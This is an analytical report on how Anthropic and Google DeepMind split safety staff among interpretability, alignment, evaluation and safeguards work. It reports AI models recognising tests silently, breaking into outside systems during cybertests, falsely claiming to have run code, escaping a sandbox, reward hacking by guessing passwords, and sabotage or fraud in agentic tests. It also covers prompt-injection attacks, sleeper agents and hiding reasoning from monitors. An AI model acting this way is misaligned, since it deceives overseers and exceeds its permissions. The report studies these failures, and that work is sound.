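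Judging by the 2025 list, the outside estimate of 40 people for all of Anthropic's technical safety research is probably too low. If most of the 27 people listed were on the interpretability team, only about 13 of the 40 would remain for everything else, including an alignment group that publishes more than the interpretability team does.

Anthropic has grown so much that the interpretability team's share of staff may have fallen even if the team kept hiring. Twenty-seven people would have been just under 3% of the company at the end of 2024. To keep that share in September 2026, the team would have needed about 150 people. There is no published evidence that it is near that size.

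### From 512 neurons to Claude

In 2021 the team found a few neurons in language models that stood for a single word or idea, but Amodei writes that the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated ones. The researchers called the cause superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents many of them with combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Neuron 1 would then respond to both cats and chairs.

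By 2023 the team was using SAEs to find such combinations in a deliberately simple model with 512 neurons. One of the resulting features represented God. Even 512 neurons can form more than 130,000 pairs, and features can involve many neurons at once, so people couldn't check all the possibilities by hand. Researchers used other AI models to do much of the labelling. A model this small needs little computing power, and at this stage progress was mostly limited by a lack of ideas.

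That changed in 2024, when Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Amodei says they found over 30 million features. By turning up a single feature, the team made a version of Claude that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations. This work required engineers to build pipelines for huge amounts of data. Amodei added that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean the team had found at most about 3% of them.

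In 2025, the team used circuit tracing to follow how features in Claude Haiku 3.5 activate one another as the model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't explain. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature helps to activate "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". The team also found that the model plans rhymes ahead when it writes poetry. They traced only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and Amodei expects a model to contain millions. Even with 27 authors on the paper, manual tracing at that rate could never cover a whole model, so the team would need to automate it or explain only selected behaviours.

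### Audits before release

Anthropic first tried interpretability as an auditing tool in an exercise that Amodei describes. One group planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other groups tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively. The exercise showed that the tools could help auditors who already knew the model had a flaw.

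By 2026 the team was examining Claude models before release. For Claude Opus 4.6, it identified groups of relevant features by comparing which ones became active on contrasting prompts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes studying transcripts with a sparse autoencoder as "unwieldy", because the autoencoder analyses each token separately and even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Many of these concern grammar or exact wording.

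One attempted fix came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, where researchers averaged a model's internal activity over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. An AI judge preferred the averaged features to ordinary ones as a description of the turn 77% of the time. But they were worse for singling out a turn from ten random ones, with a 74% success rate against 95% for ordinary features. The averaged features are better for getting the gist of a long transcript and worse for details. The test used a small open model rather than Claude.

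The team also tried a way to avoid lists of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model they wanted to study to describe a piece of its internal activity in ordinary English, and a second copy to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the second copy can't rebuild the numbers well, so training pushes the first towards fuller descriptions.

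During the Opus 4.6 audit, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but didn't mention it in its output. In a separate benchmark on deliberately misaligned models, AI auditors with the tool did better than those without it, sometimes even without access to the data that had made the model misbehave.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction but never directly checks whether a description is true, so the first copy could learn to write fluent text that misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. The approach also takes a lot of engineering work, because engineers have to train two large models for each one under study.

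Unlike basic research, an audit has to fit the launch schedule. A company that runs audits therefore needs people who keep interpretability tools working on each new model, as well as people who invent them. Anthropic warned in *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, that applying interpretability to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release.

In April 2026 the team published work on why language models sometimes show emotional behaviour, focusing on emotion concepts. It is one of three projects that Anthropic now features on the team's page, along with the natural language autoencoders and a study of internal "thoughts" that don't appear in a model's output. All three are about what a model represents or why it behaves as it does, and none is an attempt to list every part of the model. Such work probably suits people with a background in psychology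 or neuroscience better than the earlier reverse engineering did, though Anthropic hasn't described its hiring in those terms.

### Back to individual neurons

In November 2026, two Anthropic researchers returned to studying neurons, which the team had found hard to interpret. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly examined what activates it. A neuron adds one fixed list of numbers to the model's running internal state, scaled by how strongly the neuron is active. This contribution can be simple even when the things that activate the neuron look unrelated. For example, one neuron in an open model adds the name "John" both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool.

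In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model's layers. Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Other researchers had been moving in the same direction. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues had found that researchers could describe a model's activity with about as few neurons as SAE features (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in an open model, which increased its prediction error by only 2.9% (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026).

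That figure came from one model, though. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with the same limit on added error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token. An explanation made of neurons may therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

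Interpreting a model through its own neurons requires no extra training or labelled examples, which could remove much of the work of storing activity and training SAEs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

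If this holds for the largest models, a small group could do work that used to need a large one. The two posts have two authors, one of whom is a participant in the Fellows Program. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another small project from October, led by a Fellow, to improve the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates how small changes in a model's internal state would affect its output, and uses these estimates to identify the concepts present halfway through a computation. Fellows make the team harder to count because they can lead its projects without being permanent staff.

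It would be too harsh to call the years spent on SAEs a mistake. Shone and Dunlap read their neurons with the Jacobian lens, which the team introduced in 2026, and used a Claude-based agent to help choose them. Neither tool existed when the team gave up on single neurons. Their results also come from open models, so they don't settle whether Claude's neurons are equally readable.

### Amodei's 2027 target

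Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic was "doubling down on interpretability" and aimed by 2027 to reach the point where it "can reliably detect most model problems". He didn't say how many people or how much computing power this would involve, so outsiders can't check whether it happened. In the long run, he wanted something like a brain scan for AI that would have a high chance of finding problems such as deception or a desire for power. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again.

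In his essay, he said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose advanced models within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. The 2027 target seems to have been based at least partly on when he thought the world would need the tools, since he expected a fully reliable version later.

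In February 2026 Anthropic set itself an easier goal. It aimed, by 1 October, to use interpretability in its alignment assessments in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had moderate confidence in the interpretability parts of this goal and high confidence in the rest. On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that evidence from it appeared in all recent system cards, but didn't say whether that evidence had added anything behavioural tests missed. It also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than planned.

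The Opus 4.6 findings suggest that interpretability passed the easier test at least once, but the 2027 target is much harder. A company needs some idea of how many problems a method misses before it can claim that the method reliably detects most of them, so the shortfall in testing on misaligned models matters. Anthropic isn't known to have declared the target met or to have abandoned it. With 2027 a few weeks away, it has tools that find some problems but no published estimate of what proportion they find.

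### The argument over value

Returns have been slow. Anthropic started interpretability work in 2021, tried it in an auditing exercise about four years later and made it a regular part of assessments in 2026. A safety team that spent those years on better training data or tests could have improved every model the company released during them. The methods also cover only part of a model. If the team's best map contains 3% of a model's concepts, an auditor who finds no sign of deception on it can't say much about the other 97%.

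Simpler tools, such as linear probes, may also achieve more for the same effort. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, trained classifiers were still usually better than neurons at spotting harmful text. Google DeepMind's disappointing results with SAEs added to the doubts in 2025, though Anthropic's Sam Marks wrote a reply to them. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025), an eight-author post, described how DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could help solve directly.

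Anthropic's best argument for investing in interpretability is that reading what a model writes, the simplest way to inspect its thinking, is becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, safety staff will need some other way to inspect it, and probes can detect only what somebody has thought to label.

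He also points to investigations. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act. Interpretability researchers can test an answer against the model's internal activity as well as against its own explanation.

These are good reasons to employ interpretability researchers in 2026. They are a weaker defence of the original plan, because they support monitoring and investigation more than a complete account of how a model works. With its new priorities, the team concedes much of what the critics said about slow returns, a year after DeepMind's team made a similar change. Anthropic could fairly answer that its practical tools came from people who had spent years on the basic science, but nobody can say whether a smaller team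 would have built them as quickly.

### Whether the share is really larger

Anthropic's publishing record is the best evidence that it puts more into interpretability than OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. By Delaney and colleagues' count, Anthropic produced about two thirds of the three companies' interpretability papers between January 2022 and July 2024. The founders' decision to build the company partly around Olah's research also suggests a greater investment. Both are evidence about the past, and all three companies have changed their plans since the period the paper count covers.

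Author lists are also consistent with Anthropic investing more in interpretability. Anthropic's circuit tracing paper has 27 authors, against nine on OpenAI's 2024 paper about GPT-4's features and eight on DeepMind's post about its change of strategy. These counts are hard to compare because some companies credit everyone who helped and others only the main contributors, and because the three publications are very different kinds of work. OpenAI's nine authors trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, so a small group could work on roughly the same scale as Anthropic.

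Much of the remaining evidence on Anthropic's investment is reputation. Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, which implies that they were doing too little, but he runs a competitor and gave no figures. The 2025 outside estimate labeled all of Anthropic's safety researchers "interpretability", but that label isn't a measurement of how many work on it.

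In November 2026, Anthropic's website listed 50 posts for Alignment, 38 for the Frontier Red Team and 35 for Interpretability. Interpretability's share of the three safety teams' posts, about 28%, is large for a method that took years to become useful. But posts are a poor guide to headcount, and no comparable staff figures exist for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

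## Anthropic's alignment, evaluation and safeguards teams

Anthropic's interpretability researchers work alongside several other safety groups. The company isn't known to have stated the size of any of them, so an estimate of interpretability's share of safety staff has to rely on what each group does and how much it produces.

### Who does what

According to Anthropic's *Research* page, the Alignment team studies the risks of AI models and develops ways to keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". This work covers both evaluations and training methods. Jan Leike joined Anthropic in 2024 to lead this research, soon after resigning from OpenAI.

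Evan Hubinger's alignment stress-testing group looks for ways Anthropic's safety methods could fail. For *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, researchers trained models to be secretly malicious and found that some of the deception survived safety training. This is a kind of evaluation, but it tests a training method rather than a model about to be released. Three months later, Anthropic's alignment researchers reported that simple probes could detect when one of these deceptive models was about to behave dangerously. That was interpretability work, though it would count as alignment if classified by team.

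Anthropic uses this sort of evidence in its formal case that its models are safe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons for thinking that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment. One is the company's experience with training processes that staff deliberately designed to produce bad models. The others are its record with earlier models, the way it trained the current ones, and its alignment assessment.

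The Frontier Red Team does evaluations, mostly of capabilities. It covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems, and tries to anticipate what models will be able to do next. Because it belongs to the Anthropic Institute, a count of Anthropic's research staff might leave it out.

Safeguards staff mostly protect deployed models, but they also need tests to find weak protection. They can often respond faster than the people who train models. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic addressed most of the weaknesses found in one set of safeguards tests by rewriting the Claude app's system prompt. It left changes to training for later models.

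The staff who shape Claude's character work on training methods. Claude's constitution describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and much of the later training aims to make its behaviour match. Anthropic's research page doesn't list a character team, but some of this work appears on the Alignment Science blog. In one project from May 2026, researchers trained models to understand the content of such a document before alignment training. In another, researchers searched for types of user question that reliably make a model act out of character.

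| Group | Main job | Kind of work | Posts on Anthropic's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, including stress-testing | Making models behave as intended and checking whether they do | Training methods and evaluations | 50 |
| Frontier Red Team | Finding out what models can do | Evaluations | 38 |
| Interpretability | Explaining how models work internally | Interpretability | 35 |
| Societal Impacts | Studying how people use AI | None of the three | 30 |
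| Safeguards | Protecting deployed models | Mainly safeguards, with some evaluations | No separate count |
| Character and constitution | Setting out Claude's values and training it to follow them | Training methods | No separate count |

The post counts are Anthropic's own figures from late November 2026. Interpretability accounts for 28% of the top three teams' posts, or 23% if Societal Impacts is also counted as safety research. Adding the 78 posts Anthropic lists on economics, engineering and science would lower interpretability's share to 15% of the total.

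These percentages don't measure shares of staff. The table has no separate count for Safeguards, and Alignment and Interpretability publish much of their work on their own blogs. Posts also differ greatly in size, and the Alignment Science blog is partly for early findings that its researchers don't think deserve a full publication. The counter may also be out of date, because the site apparently showed the same three totals in May, and the Alignment team has posted there at least twice since.

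### A year of alignment research

The Alignment Science blog gives a better idea of how alignment researchers divide their effort. It published 34 research posts from August 2025 to July 2026. The table groups them based on their one-line summaries, so the division is an inference.

| Kind of work | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 19 | 56% |
| Training methods | 11 | 32% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 6% |
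| Safeguards | 1 | 3% |
| Theory | 1 | 3% |

Four of the 19 evaluation posts could reasonably go in other categories. Two are tests of methods for making models safer or more honest, which might count as training. Another is a test of monitoring systems, which are a safeguard, and the last is a broad study of whether failing models pursue wrong goals or just act incoherently. Moving all four would still leave evaluations ahead, by 15 posts to 13. The low count for interpretability is not very informative, because the interpretability team publishes elsewhere.

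At least nine of the evaluation posts are about building or checking tests. Petri and Bloom, for example, are open-source tools that use AI to generate and run tests on other models. A few people with good tools can run thousands of tests, so extensive testing doesn't necessarily mean a large testing staff.

AI agents are also starting to do training research. In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which agents proposed ideas and ran experiments on weak-to-strong training, a problem OpenAI's Superalignment team studied in 2023. The agents outperformed human researchers. They are a narrow version of the automated alignment researcher that Leike had wanted to build at OpenAI. If the method spreads, headcount will become an even worse measure of how much work a company puts into a problem.

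#### Changing training

Inoculation prompting, from October 2025, is a clear example of research that changes how a model learns. It addresses reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without really doing it. For example, a model learning to write code might produce a program that passes the listed tests but fails on everything else. If many training examples contain this trick, the model usually learns it.

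The researchers left the bad examples in the training data but changed each prompt to ask the model to cheat. After training on these examples, the model didn't cheat when it received normal instructions. This may be because the prompts requested the cheating, so the model learned to cheat when asked rather than as a general habit. The method is useful because bad examples can be hard to find and remove, although someone still has to know roughly what kind of cheating the data contain.

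*Teaching Claude Why*, from May 2026, is about agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful actions nobody asked for. A model trained on the exact situations in its tests might pass every test and still misbehave in new situations, so the researchers studied how well different kinds of safety training carry over. Anthropic presents the work as research on how it has reduced the problem.

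#### Testing models

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* followed two months later. Its four cases of sabotage, fraud, false labels and coached whistleblowers come from models made by several developers, so the problem isn't limited to Claude. The false labels are especially awkward for safety staff because, if a company uses one model's labels to build or check a monitor for other models, false ones could make the monitor miss the behaviour it is supposed to catch. Case studies can't establish how often such conduct happens, only that a model is capable of it.

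Some tests are also meant to influence people outside the company. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the alignment-science team saying that the point of an earlier blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". That purpose doesn't make the result wrong, but it complicates the count, because a test designed to be memorable may be less informative for the people approving a release than a dull one.

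In the autumn, the Alignment team investigated incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests run by a partner company. The partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August.

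Staff then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, more than any team could have read by hand, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

In a separate case, Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

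In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier system cards, so its evaluators had noticed them before the incidents became public, but neither training nor safeguards had dealt with them well enough.

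### One release, several teams

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for approved users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports results by subject rather than by team, so readers have to use each team's job to infer which team produced a finding.

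#### What the tests found

Most of the findings came from tests. The broadest was an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions, based on roughly 2,100 scenarios written mostly by people. In each session, an investigator model set up a situation, played the user and invented or supplied the tools. Another model then scored the tested model's behaviour on several dozen measures. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was more likely than Opus 5 to believe people's unverifiable claims that they had permission for something harmful.

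Anthropic used capability tests to help choose safeguards. It concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

Other tests showed how a safeguard against one danger can expose users to another. When Fable 5.1's misuse filters detect a cybersecurity request, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Outside testers attacked the system by hiding malicious instructions in material that it would read during coding tasks. With the system's extra defences off, the strongest attack succeeded 57% of the time. Every success came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. Turning on a defence that looks for hidden instructions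 cut the overall rate to 13%. Neither a filter team nor a training team would necessarily have found this problem by itself.

An outside partner found that, in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had exploited a flaw in the partner's sandbox to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. Anthropic's own evaluations had missed this behavior. The partner fixed the flaw, and Anthropic added measures of sandbox escape to its audit. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity because the model hadn't hidden what it did or changed anything outside the test.

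#### What internal inspection found

For the internal inspection, an AI investigator used the interpretability team's natural language autoencoders to describe the model's internal activity in words. It mostly examined an early version of the model, in transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Interpretability could therefore explain suspicious behaviour, but was unlikely to find problems in transcripts that looked fine.

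In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game in two versions. It reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it could not run code. A careful reader could have spotted the false claim from the transcript. Descriptions of the model's internal activity added evidence that it had registered the result as made up, which suggests the claim was closer to a lie than a mistake.

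Another case would have been harder to detect from behaviour. Over many simulated months, the model gave sensible support to a user who had come to depend on it. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the conversation appeared in descriptions of the model's internal activity as a "reward-model scoring example". Good behaviour is less reassuring if the model thinks someone is grading it. Anthropic found the issues consistent with those in earlier models and didn't consider any of them a sign of significant misalignment.

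#### What changed in training

The clearest change in training came from staff reviewing Mythos 5.1's attempts at tasks during training, rather than from the audit or the interpretability tools. Models learn to use computers by practising in "environments", which are simulated computers with tasks and automatic scoring. The staff noticed that some environments rewarded destructive actions. A few tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, so the model could score points by guessing common passwords or creating its own access keys.

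Staff then built a new test from environments without this fault to see whether the habit had spread. Every Claude model they tested, including Mythos 5.1, tried to get past the login screen in every task. In about 20% of attempts, Mythos 5.1 did something more extreme.

Anthropic checked all its computer-use environments and found that around half either rewarded cheating or made it possible. It removed them from future training runs until it could improve them, and added new ones that discourage cheating. The original checks had missed the problem partly because they used older, weaker models that couldn't find the ways to cheat, and partly because nobody had rechecked old environments after the checks improved. These changes came too late for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released with a tendency to cheat.

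| Finding | How people found it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The model guesses passwords | Review of training, then a new test | Anthropic removed about half of the computer-use environments from future training |
| It could help someone make a known weapon | Capability tests | Anthropic kept its existing biological safeguards |
| It read files outside its sandbox | Outside testing | The partner fixed the flaw and Anthropic extended its audit |
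| It registered that it was inventing a result | Internal inspection | Anthropic judged that it wasn't a significant concern |

#### The next two releases

Anthropic published another *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, covering a similar range of tests. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next two models on 9 November. Anthropic had now released models three times in ten weeks, and each release needed a new round of assessment.

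Investigators using interpretability tools judged that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Behavioural tests can't measure this directly, and the finding weakens confidence in their results. But cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, the people approving a release can't correct the other results for the model's awareness.

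Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. He thought most of these decisions were good, but he disputed the one on AI's ability to speed up AI research.

### The interpretability label

About 54% of the three teams' posts concern evaluations, 31% interpretability and 13% training methods, if the Alignment team's 50 posts on the main site divide in the same way as those on its blog and all the Frontier Red Team's posts count as evaluations. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, the main section on the model's internals fills about four of the 125 pages on risks, safeguards and alignment. This evidence doesn't support describing Anthropic as mainly an interpretability company.

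Staff numbers probably support the same conclusion. Interpretability seems to employ a few dozen people. For it to make up most of Anthropic's safety staff, Alignment, the Frontier Red Team, Safeguards and the character staff would together have to employ fewer people than that, which is hard to believe of a company with about 5,300 employees and this many releases to test. The label probably comes instead from comparing Anthropic with OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

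The share for training methods is the hardest to estimate, and 13% is almost certainly too low. Repairing half of a company's computer-use environments takes a lot of skilled work, but it appeared as a few paragraphs in a system card rather than as a separate post.

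## How Google DeepMind divides its AGI safety staff

Less is publicly known about Google DeepMind's safety staff than about Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team describes its research at length, but its last two summaries came nearly two years apart, in August 2024 and July 2026. DeepMind isn't known to have published the size of any of the team's subgroups. Most of the evidence comes from the people who run the team, with little other evidence to check it against.

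### A research group inside a much larger company

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016. By August 2024, the team was divided into AGI Alignment, which included subgroups for scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability, and Frontier Safety, which tested models for dangerous capabilities and developed the company's safety framework. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team, with co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor.

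The team was part of an AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Dragan. Another part, Gemini Safety, trained the current Gemini models to behave safely and used automated attacks to look for weaknesses. A smaller effort, Voices of All in Alignment, worked on training methods that allow for people's different values and viewpoints.

DeepMind published little of this practical work, and its AGI safety researchers had mostly chosen not to do it. One of them guessed in 2024 that doing only this work would slow their research about tenfold.

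The table shows the team's areas in July 2026, as Shah and Farquhar describe them. The last column is an inference from those descriptions.

| Area | Examples of its work | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Alignment | Improving how Gemini is trained | Training methods |
| Amplified Oversight | Debate between models, and help for human raters | Training methods |
| Alignment Evaluations | Honeypots and automated audits for sabotage | Evaluations |
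| Frontier Safety | Capability tests and risk assessments | Evaluations |
| Language Model Interpretability | Probes and investigations of suspicious behaviour | Interpretability |
| Agent Control and Monitorability | Monitors for AI agents working inside Google | Mainly safeguards |
| Causal Alignment | Working out an agent's beliefs and goals from experiments | Mainly theory |

Training methods and evaluations have two areas each and interpretability has one, but the areas could differ greatly in size. In December 2025 an outsider, g-leech (2025), outlined the structure with different boundaries, putting alignment evaluations and control under Frontier Safety. The outline also included a mitigations group in Frontier Safety, which worked on banning accounts and training models to refuse harmful requests. The change by July may reflect a real reorganisation or just a different way of describing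 the same people.

Managers don't assign most of these researchers to a subject. In early 2025 Shah told applicants that team members could choose their own projects if they persuaded him that the work could improve safety and found enough colleagues to join them. He guessed that his own views determined about half of the team's priorities, but said he had made that number up. Frontier Safety assigned people to tasks somewhat more often. So the split between kinds of work has depended partly on what individual researchers wanted to do, which may be one reason DeepMind has never announced a target for it.

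### How many people

The team said in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Together, those increases nearly doubled its size in about 20 months. When a reader asked how big it was, a team member said any figure from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. That range excluded staff who worked on the safety of current products or on resistance to attacks.

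| Date | People | Who is included | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 16 to 26 | AGI alignment and frontier safety | Inference from the growth rates |
| August 2024 | 30 to 50 | AGI alignment and frontier safety | Informal company statement |
| 2025 | 30 | Full-time technical safety researchers | Outside estimate |
| Late 2025 | More than 40 | "GDM's safety team" | Reader's comment |
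| 2026 | No figure found | AGI Safety and Alignment Team | |

A reader's comment that the team had "more than 40" people in 2025 was probably closer than the estimate of 30 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Thirty would mean that the team hadn't grown since August 2024, even by its narrowest definition. But "more than 40" is also within the 2024 range, so it isn't evidence that the team kept growing.

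In early 2025 the team told applicants that Anthropic's safety team was probably much larger than its own, and that OpenAI's had probably been about the same size as its own before people began to leave. The OpenAI comparison fits Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people were working on AGI safety there in early 2024. The gap with Anthropic has probably widened. Shah told 80,000 Hours in late 2025 that his team was hiring "quite a bit less" than Anthropic and OpenAI, although by July 2026 it was advertising roles in all its areas.

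DeepMind's team said that none of its projects was short of computing power in early 2025. It thought that a modest percentage increase in people would do about ten times as much good as the same percentage increase in computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, complained of having too few chips. If DeepMind's team was right, headcount is a better guide to its capacity than it would have been for Superalignment.

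### Training first, monitoring as a backup

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an April 2025 DeepMind paper with about 30 authors, explains how the different kinds of work should fit together. It deals mainly with misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm, and misalignment, in which the model acts against its developers' intentions.

For misuse, evaluators are supposed to identify a model's dangerous capabilities so that other staff can restrict access to the model, train it to refuse and monitor its use. For misalignment, the plan relies on training to produce a well-behaved model, then on monitoring and security to limit the damage if training fails. Interpretability has a supporting role in both parts of the plan.

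One of the training methods, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), is meant to prevent cheating even when nobody can spot it. Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then the program itself. It could write very easy tests and then a bad program that passes them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also strengthens the earlier decision to write easy tests. With MONA, an overseer scores each step separately by how useful it looks for the overall goal, and the results of later steps don't affect that score, so the model gains nothing by writing easy tests.

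However, an overseer may also mark down a brilliant step that it doesn't understand. Shah accepts this drawback, though he thinks it could shrink if the model explained its plans or if other AI systems helped the overseer.

The monitoring part of the plan depends heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Researchers had shown that this text often doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer, and many doubted that it was worth reading. Shah's team replied that these cases tend to involve easy questions. In a standard language model, information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text the model produces, so a model that has to reason through many steps must write some of them down.

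That argument doesn't guarantee that people will understand what the model writes, so the team also measures how readable the reasoning is and tests how well models can hide things from a monitor. In a post about the approach, Google DeepMind (2025) said that a monitor unsure whether an action is safe should reject it or flag it for review. According to the same post, interpretability research aims to make AI decisions more transparent, which would make monitoring easier.

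Much of this work needs engineers more than it needs alignment researchers. Shah wants Google to treat its own AI agents as it would an employee who might be working against it. Each agent would have its own identity and a few permissions, and would have to justify each request for more. He expects DeepMind, in the medium term, to rely mainly on such controls to argue that a misaligned Gemini couldn't do serious harm inside the company. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours, the engineers being hired for this were joining the security team, so a count of Shah's team would leave them out even though the plan depends on them.

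### What the Frontier Safety Framework demands

The Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. Evaluators must judge whether each important new model might have reached one. In 2024 the team reported dangerous-capability tests for Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and the open model Gemma 2. In late 2025 DeepMind published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro under the framework.

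Under the framework, DeepMind can sometimes clear a new model using recent test results from an earlier one, because it sets its warning thresholds below the level it considers dangerous. Shah prefers this to testing everything just before release, because tight launch schedules push evaluators towards tests that are quick to run. The approach depends on capabilities improving fairly smoothly. Shah thinks a model's inclination to misbehave could change more suddenly, since small changes late in training can have large effects. DeepMind therefore runs some behavioural tests before every launch, such as whether a model will incite violence, and won't launch a model that does too badly on them.

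New versions of the framework have given evaluators more to measure and keep measuring. The second version included a section on misalignment, which Shah and Farquhar say was a first for any company, and gave more detail about safeguards. The third added harmful manipulation. Version 3.1 added lower capability levels for less severe risks, with lighter obligations.

They also have to rebuild old tests. The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests changed substantially between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 as the team learned where models were becoming useful. In the cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges, but it solved one by an easier route that the designers hadn't intended. Experts had to review that result, and judged that the model could probably have solved the harder version. Shah said a second cybersecurity test was good enough to inform the release decision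 but too unfinished for DeepMind to publish its scores.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, worried that companies raise the threshold for danger whenever a model gets close to it. Shah answered that improving the tests can look much like moving the goalposts to people outside the company. He is right, but this also means that readers can't tell from the published reports which is happening. Shah would rather have outside auditors examine the tests in detail, and they could at least tell whether a test had been improved or just changed to suit the company.

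Several teams contribute to each assessment. The Gemini 3 Pro report used the AGI safety team's tests of stealth and situational awareness, while partner teams supplied work on manipulation and cyberattacks. Some of the AGI safety team's research reduces the amount of testing needed. The team worked with Epoch AI to develop a way to combine many benchmark scores into one measure of general ability, which helps staff choose the models that most need a full assessment.

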